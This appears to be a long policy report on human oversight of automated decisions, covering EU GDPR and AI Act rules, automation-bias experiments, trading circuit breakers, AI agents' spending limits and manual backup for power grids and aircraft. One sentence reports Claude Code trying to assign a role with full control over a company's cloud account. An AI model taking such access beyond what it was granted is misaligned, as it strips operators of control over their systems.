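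A drone that must wait for an operator's permission becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, so a strict rule requiring human approval would give the enemy an easy defense. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about losing contact with its leaders and gave officers in a bunker the authority to decide, but a drone cannot carry an officer. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which are immune to radio jamming but limit the drones' range.

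Verification is difficult too. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. They did so by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that AI has no comparable test. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

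Inspectors could not easily confirm that a nuclear launch system or an armed drone waits for human approval. Governments can accept that uncertainty about nuclear launches because a rival would gain little by secretly automating them. The uncertainty matters more for drones because a rival that secretly removed the approval step from 10,000 of them could win battles.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008. Most countries joined the resulting treaties, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still discourage manufacturers and make the weapons less acceptable. Countries that expect to fight would be the most likely to leave it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine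 treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

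## The European Union's human oversight requirements

The European Union has binding rules on how far organisations may leave civilian decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to machines. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions in which no person takes part. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The EU postponed this requirement days before it was due to apply. Experiments also give reason to doubt that human reviewers will correct enough mistakes.

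### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

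Because of the word "solely", it might seem easy to get round the rule by letting a computer decide and paying a clerk to confirm each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play in running AI systems, points out that such a clerk is formally a human in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight.

A woman in Germany who was refused a loan brought a similar problem to court. SCHUFA, a private company that calculates how likely people are to repay, had given the lender a poor rating of her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual lending decisions.

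The EU's highest court rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. The EU judges held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already the decision. SCHUFA's software calculated the score alone, so Article 22 applied whatever a bank employee did afterwards. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method, and the bank could not have done so because it didn't know the method.

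The court considered who had real authority over the loan, whereas under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 only formal authority to select a target matters. The European test is harder to evade, but applying it requires evidence of how often people depart from the machine's advice.

The judges did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. It covers a score that settles nearly every application, but might not cover one that settles two thirds of them. The judges also did not ban credit scoring. As the law firm Michalsons notes, they sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law authorises it. That court had already expressed serious doubts about the law, because it regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

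### A duty to make override possible

Article 14 covers AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses, and AI built into products such as medical devices can also count. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to:

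- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the penalties that could make oversight effective, stresses that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Article 14 is therefore closer to human supervision, while Article 22 encourages human approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that good supervision may protect people better than formal approval. That is plausible for faults that show up across many decisions, but a supervisor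 who sees few individual cases will probably miss a single unjust refusal.

The provision on automation bias is weak because overseers must only be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and a person can know about it and still give in to it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button and a training manual, but it is much harder to check whether anyone would use the button in time.

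The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and a government can exempt its own police by passing such a law.

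The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble leaves the use of lethal force to international law. The Act's oversight requirement will therefore cover a bank's credit model but not an army's targeting software.

### Why the EU postponed the duty

Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

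The official reasons for the delay are mostly practical. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs more than was justified. They also mentioned competitiveness, but as a reason to help firms that face overlapping product rules, not as a reason for the delay.

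Critics had attacked the plan when the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, who called the wider package "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Finance Watch, a campaign group, warned that biased models could deny people loans without their knowledge. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and wanted the Commission to go further.

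There were real practical reasons for the delay. The head of the TIC Council, which represents the companies that test products for compliance, said that many governments had missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and that the testing companies could not be authorised until they did. Governments' own failure to prepare for the rule therefore became a reason to postpone it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such limits, but in this case slow administration was enough to delay one.

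Some systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without the tools Article 14 requires. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption, but companies and regulators will have to agree on which updates count as substantial, as the Pentagon must when it modifies an autonomous weapon.

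The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. From February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now take steps to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The postponed rules include stricter training requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

Legislators did, however, reject a Commission proposal to stop registering systems whose providers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley. The register lets outsiders find companies that have exempted themselves. The postponement also does not change Article 22. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until December 2027, contracts will largely determine whether a high-risk system has a real human backup.

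### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Researchers criticised rules like these before the EU adopted the AI Act. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking that oversight policies require. In his view, such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable.

A recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington supports him. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. Some recommendations favoured candidates of a particular race, although four of the five were equally qualified. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap* reports that there were 528 participants and that they copied the AI's bias almost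 perfectly. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

The candidates in that experiment were equally good, so nothing in their files showed participants that the advice was wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants could see the report table on the screen, and the researchers had planted errors in four of the seven figures they scored.

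Reviewers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who approved everything would have scored 43%, so checking helped, but the reviewers still made many mistakes even though they could look up the answers. They spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones, and people who took more time were no more accurate.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was too small or because the task was hard. Half the reviewers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them accept more errors but reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Reviewers' attitudes to AI mattered more than either measure. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

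These reviewers were paid online workers with no stake in the outcome, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, and the bias was much weaker in those three.

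The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on the kind of decision the AI Act covers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

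One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

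Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, and their overrides did not remove the AI's bias. Article 14 addresses the risk that reviewers trust a system too much, but these reviewers would have needed help identifying which recommendations to reject.

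### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can do harm by reversing correct decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 15 and misses 35. If she also reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 errors. The total is then 54, four more than if nobody had checked.

To break even, she would have to correct as many errors as she introduces. That means catching 19 of the 50, or 38%. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions the system gets wrong and *r* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses, the catch rate she needs is

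*r*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

The table shows how this changes with the quality of the system if she always reverses 2% of the correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer introduces | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 19.8 | Impossible |

Even a careless reviewer can improve a bad system, but a reviewer who catches every error will still make a very accurate system worse if she also reverses 2% of its correct decisions. As AI improves, organisations can therefore argue more convincingly that human review lowers quality, and removing it also saves them the reviewer's salary.

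By the same arithmetic, the results of Beck and colleagues do not apply to a more accurate system. More than half of their scored figures were wrong, so rejecting figures was often right. Reviewers who scored 68% on that mixture would improve a batch with 5% errors only if they wrongly rejected fewer than about 2.4% of the correct figures. Choosing sceptical reviewers might lower accuracy in such a batch, because sceptics reject more correct figures.

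An error count gives every error the same weight, though errors are seldom equally harmful. In the example with 50 errors, review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. Even the inattentive testers in Anthropic's experiment may have been worth having if one dangerous command could wipe a company's records. This difference in harm is the best argument for human review as protection against catastrophe, but it holds only if the reviewer catches the rare disastrous error. A reviewer who does well on everyday errors may still miss it.

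The two-person check makes sense for the same reason. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are face matches, and police act only if two reviewers like the one above both confirm a match. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about 25 false matches get through instead of 35 with one reviewer. But the two reviewers also reject about 38 correct matches instead of 19, so total errors rise to about 62. That may be acceptable if a false match leads police to detain an innocent person. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers trust the software for the same reason, since they will tend to miss the same false matches.

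Another way to improve review is to send people only the decisions most likely to be wrong. If the system could pick out 100 doubtful cases that contained 30 of the 50 errors, the same reviewer would correct nine and introduce one or two, leaving about 42 errors. But nobody would check the errors the system made with high confidence.

Other remedies aim to improve how reviewers make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs and making them think slowly and deliberately. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance, showing decision-makers data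 on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring outcomes.

Monitoring outcomes matters most for discrimination, which a reviewer can rarely see in a single case. Each choice between two good applicants may be defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone counts how many women the firm has turned down. A reviewer who can override every decision could therefore find each one reasonable and approve them all, even though the system discriminates.

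An organisation could also test its reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did, and repeat the test in case they lose skill over time. Article 14 does not require such tests. Without one, an employer cannot easily tell a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 20%. In the example above, the first reviewer would reduce the number of errors from 50 to 49, and the second would raise it to 59.

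## Automatic limits on machine trading

A single trading program can send more than 1,000 share orders a second, so no human could check them one by one. Financial regulators therefore let computers trade without human approval, but require automatic limits on how much they trade and at what prices. Most trading programs are far simpler than today's AI systems, but these limits block orders the same way whatever software sent them.

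### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators found the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The 9% setting was itself a cap, presumably meant to keep the program from overwhelming the buyers. But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. As prices fell, high-speed traders bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and let the program sell more just as the market became more fragile. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If reselling doubles the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although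 nobody new wants to own them.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and US markets fell more than 5% within minutes. An automatic pause helped end the fall in futures. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the futures exchange, told the Senate that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. That triggered the pause, which stopped trading for five seconds, long enough for new orders to arrive. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, even though the program kept selling for more than five minutes.

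Individual shares had no such pause. Many traders had withdrawn from the market, and a few shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A halt for the whole stock market existed, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. The exchanges soon added temporary halts for single stocks, and in April 2011 they proposed the price bands that replaced those halts, according to *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

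### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

By 2012 the SEC's Market Access Rule also required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded certain limits. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, did not comply with it. On August 1, 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The software still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares this function had traded, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software used the same on-switch as the old function, so orders meant for the new software activated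 the old function on the eighth server. Because the function no longer counted the shares it had traded, it kept trading after it had filled an order.

The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, and they ended at more than 3,000 times the limit. Passing it did not stop the orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent them. Knight relied on employees watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

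Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technical staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, another system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

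Knight's managers had the authority to disconnect the system at any moment, but they had no quick way to find out what was wrong. Their yearly reviews had not helped, because staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order software itself failed. When a different error cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, the firm fixed that problem without investigating further.

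The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, after Knight had merged with another trading firm. Knight's trading loss was far larger than the fine and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their systems.

### One order, several checks

Before the Market Access Rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. Skipping the checks saved time, which fast traders value, and some brokers took their customers' word that they had their own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

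The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, ended naked access. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have implausible prices or sizes, and it must run all these checks itself.

Suppose a hedge fund's program wants to buy 10,000 shares of a large company that trades at $25. It will pay up to $25.10 a share, or $251,000 in total. The broker's computer might apply these checks, with hypothetical limits:

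1. **Size:** no order may exceed $1 million, so this one passes.
2. **Price:** no order may offer more than 3% above the current price, so it passes again.
3. **Duplicates:** the fund has not just sent a string of identical orders.
4. **Credit:** the fund may have $50 million in positions and unfilled orders. It already has $49.8 million, so this order would take it to $50.051 million, and the computer rejects it.

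The program tries again with 7,000 shares, which would cost at most $175,700, and the broker sends that order to the exchange.

The credit check matters most in a failure like Knight's. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have blocked almost none of them.

Under the exchanges' "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan, most large companies' shares may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock's average is $25, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the highest bid reaches $26.25 and traders neither fill nor withdraw the bids at that price within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. These price bands are wider for smaller companies and low-priced shares.

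These pauses are routine. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 of them in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Prices touched the edge of a band 97,195 times, but traders usually cleared the orders there before a pause began.

The broadest limit halts the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

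Since January 2018, European Union technical standards have also required firms that trade by algorithm to be able, in an emergency, to immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange. This cannot undo completed trades, and it would have done little for Knight unless someone also stopped the system from sending new orders. Another rule in the same standards might have helped more. It requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee decides to turn it back on.

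### Whether halts calm a market

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large investment and trading firms.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern Time) | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
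|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so the halts did not end the selling. A halt can still be useful if it gives traders time to find buyers and check that their systems work. The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm.

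Critics of such halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it traps them, and so trigger it. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. Selling pressure eased afterwards, on average. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

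This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers four halts in ten days, when the Federal Reserve was also intervening. Much of it comes from the exchanges that operate the halts. In China, halts seem to have made a fall worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On January 7, the market reached the second threshold within two minutes of reopening after the first halt. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days.

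The American halts also had a problem with their thresholds. Before three of the four halts in 2020, E-mini futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5%. Futures could not trade any lower, so traders could not see how much further prices would fall until the stock market opened. The futures exchange later widened its limit to 7% to match the one for shares.

### Why the caps have lasted

Voluntary caps would have been easy to abandon, because a broker that skipped the checks could offer customers faster trading. Some brokers did so before 2011. The Market Access Rule removed that advantage by applying to every broker on every exchange. Nearly all commenters on the proposed rule supported its general aim.

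Enforcement also relies less on fines than in most industries, because a broker or an exchange can refuse an order before it has any effect. A computer can do this because the limits are set in dollars, shares and percentages, whereas the Pentagon's directive requires an "appropriate" level of human control, which someone would have to judge in the moment.

The Market Access Rule still leaves some room for judgement, because each broker chooses its own limits. A broker might set generous limits to attract customers, but it is responsible for the trades they make through it and could have to cover the losses, which can be as large as Knight's.

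The caps may survive mainly because they cost firms so little. They stop a program only when it trades far more than usual or at strange prices, so firms keep nearly all the profit from letting machines decide. A rule that a person must approve every trade would have destroyed high-speed trading, and the industry would have fought it. The caps are therefore good evidence that competitors will accept a limit on how much damage a machine can do, but much weaker evidence that they will accept one on how many decisions they hand over.

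The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures such as the E-mini, tried to go further. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have made many automated trading firms register with it, test their programs and keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. The firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets. A 2016 revision would have required the commissioners to approve each demand for code, but the opposition continued. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and instead adopted broad principles requiring exchanges to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.

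Exchanges know their own markets well, which is a fair reason to leave the details to them, but they also earn fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain. When the CFTC scaled back its plans, it kept the kind of rule that blocks bad orders and dropped the proposal to let officials examine how trading programs choose their orders. Blocking bad orders may be enough for a simple program, but it is less reassuring for an AI system that could do harm in ways that no limit on orders would detect.

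### Two tests in 2026

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish several older trading rules, including one that protects the best available prices. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) says the Market Access Rule would need conforming amendments because it refers to one of the rules that would be abolished. Although the SEC was keen to deregulate, it apparently saw no need to loosen the Market Access Rule's caps.

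The second test was longer trading hours. Several US exchanges planned to begin trading through the night on December 6, 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas. Overnight trades made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), and analysts expect prices to swing more when so few people are trading.

The exchanges asked for price bands to start on the same night, and the SEC agreed in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The overnight bands are much looser than the daytime ones. They are based on two earlier prices, the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m., and run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale by 7:45 p.m. is at $96, it can trade overnight between $76.80 and $120.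 Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of a band, though an exchange may halt it.

The exchanges copied the 20% figure from private trading venues that were already open at night. The resulting limit is weak, but it applies to every venue from the start. The exchanges must also report on how it works before they propose a permanent version. The EU, by contrast, postponed its human oversight rules for AI systems that companies were already selling.

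### AI agents with money to spend

The Market Access Rule applies whatever software produced an order, so an AI agent that buys shares through a US broker faces the same checks as any other program. The rule does not cover ordinary purchases. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse". Dots can make purchases and send emails through accounts the user connects.

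A bank or card company can act as the broker does here, since it can decline a payment that exceeds the customer's limit. But if a user connects cards from three banks with limits of $5,000 each, the agent can spend $15,000, and each bank sees only its own share. The Market Access Rule addresses this within one broker by requiring the broker to add up everything a customer does there. For a personal agent, someone would have to add up the spending across all the user's accounts, and the company that runs the agent is probably best placed to do so.

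A spending limit also doesn't cover actions that cost nothing. An email accepting a supplier's offer could commit the user to more than all three cards allow, yet no bank would check it. Claude Code also spent nothing when it tried to assign a role with full control over a company's cloud account. A limit on such actions has to specify them, because there is no amount to measure.

### When every order is within its limit

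A cap on each customer does not limit what many customers do together. If 2,000 funds each sell $10 million of the same shares, each may be well within its credit limit, but together they sell $20 billion. That is about five times the value of the contracts the seller set out to sell in May 2010.

AI could make a market crash more likely if many firms use the same few models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that such firms might take similar positions and then amplify a shock by reacting to it in the same way. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's main economies, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. It also highlighted the firms' dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. Neither body had found that AI had caused a crash.

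Price bands and market-wide halts offer some protection because they respond to the combined effect of all orders. Personal AI agents can also act together in places without such safeguards. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. If millions of people let agents move their savings, one alarming report could prompt many of those agents to empty accounts at the same bank within minutes, each with its owner's permission. The bank could suspend withdrawals, but fear of a suspension might bring the run forward, much as the magnet effect leads traders to sell before an expected halt.

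Caps can also fail to stop a slow change. The daytime price band moves with the average price of the last five minutes, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose 39% in an hour without leaving its band. The market-wide halt does not have this weakness, because its trigger is a fall from a fixed point, the previous day's close.

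Authority granted in small steps can escape a limit in the same way. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent spend $10,000 a month and raises the cap by 20% every quarter because the last quarter went well. After three years the cap is about $89,000, though no single increase looked large and the agent never exceeded its limit. The firm could guard against this by measuring each increase from the level approved at the last full review instead of from the current cap. If it required a new review before the cap could exceed twice that level, the fourth increase would trigger one at the end of the first year.

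## Keeping people able to run power grids, aircraft and clinics

A stock exchange can stop trading when a program goes wrong, and investors can wait. A power grid or an aircraft in flight can't be paused, so if the software running it fails, or people have to switch it off, somebody must take over at once. The right to override software is useless if nobody can do its work. For example, the furniture maker's managing director could switch off the purchasing system at any time, but then no timber would arrive.

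People also need skill to recognise when the machine is wrong. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* points out that people keep this skill through practice, and that AI is now doing the work they used to practise on. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may stop noticing when a clause is missing, because she learned to notice such things by drafting contracts herself. Duties to preserve human capacity aim to prevent this loss of skill.

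### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also disabled devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers there remotely.

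The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016). Repairing the control systems took much longer. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were still operating breakers by hand.

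The attack did not involve AI, but a utility that had to disconnect a faulty AI system would face much the same task. The recovery depended on equipment as well as people. Zetter noted that many American grid control systems have no manual backup, so recovering from a similar attack there could be harder. A company that replaces old equipment can lose its manual backup without anyone deciding to give it up.

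### What North American grid operators must do

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that grid operators in the United States and much of Canada must obey. In the United States, a company can be fined more than $1 million a day for a violation. Congress made such standards mandatory after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without the operators noticing, so they did not know their power lines were shutting down.

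The companies that run the high-voltage network must staff their control rooms with operators who have passed NERC's examination and kept their certificates valid. These companies must also act to keep the network stable, if necessary by giving orders to others. A power plant that receives such an order must comply unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Operators can also refuse planned maintenance on their monitoring equipment, which protects their ability to see what is happening.

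These rules give operators formal authority and provide some assurance that they are competent. A certified operator must be on duty, but the certification rule does not specify how much she must decide herself, so a utility could let an AI system choose each action and have her confirm it. NERC also requires a yearly test of backup control facilities, lasting at least two hours. Backup centres use computers too, so passing the test does not show that people could run the grid without automation.

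Crews outside the control room get little training. NERC's standards require field staff with unusual tasks in the plan for restarting the grid to have at least two hours of restoration training every two years, about 0.05% of their working time. The standards also largely exclude local distribution, the part of the system that the attackers hit in Ukraine.

### Advice on using AI in industrial control

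In December 2025, nine cyber security agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. The American agency CISA led the work with its Australian counterpart.

The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. It warns that when AI controls a process directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises companies to decide in advance how poorly an AI system may perform before they switch back to a system without AI, and to require suppliers to let operators turn AI features off.

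The guidance also lists skill decay as a risk. It advises companies to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear. It treats human approval partly as training, because people who keep making decisions stay better prepared for an emergency.

All of this guidance is voluntary, as the document's disclaimer states, and it does not override binding rules such as NERC's. The document does not specify practice hours or minimum staffing. Its advice on fallback lets a company revert to "traditional automation or manual" control. Reverting to older automation is often safer because it is fast and well tested, but a company could follow that advice for years without anyone practising manual control.

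### Air France 447 and flying by hand

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

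The sensors recovered within about a minute, and a crew that kept the aircraft level could probably have flown on. France's accident investigators found in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Skill decay explains only part of the accident, because the co-pilots had never properly learned this skill. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

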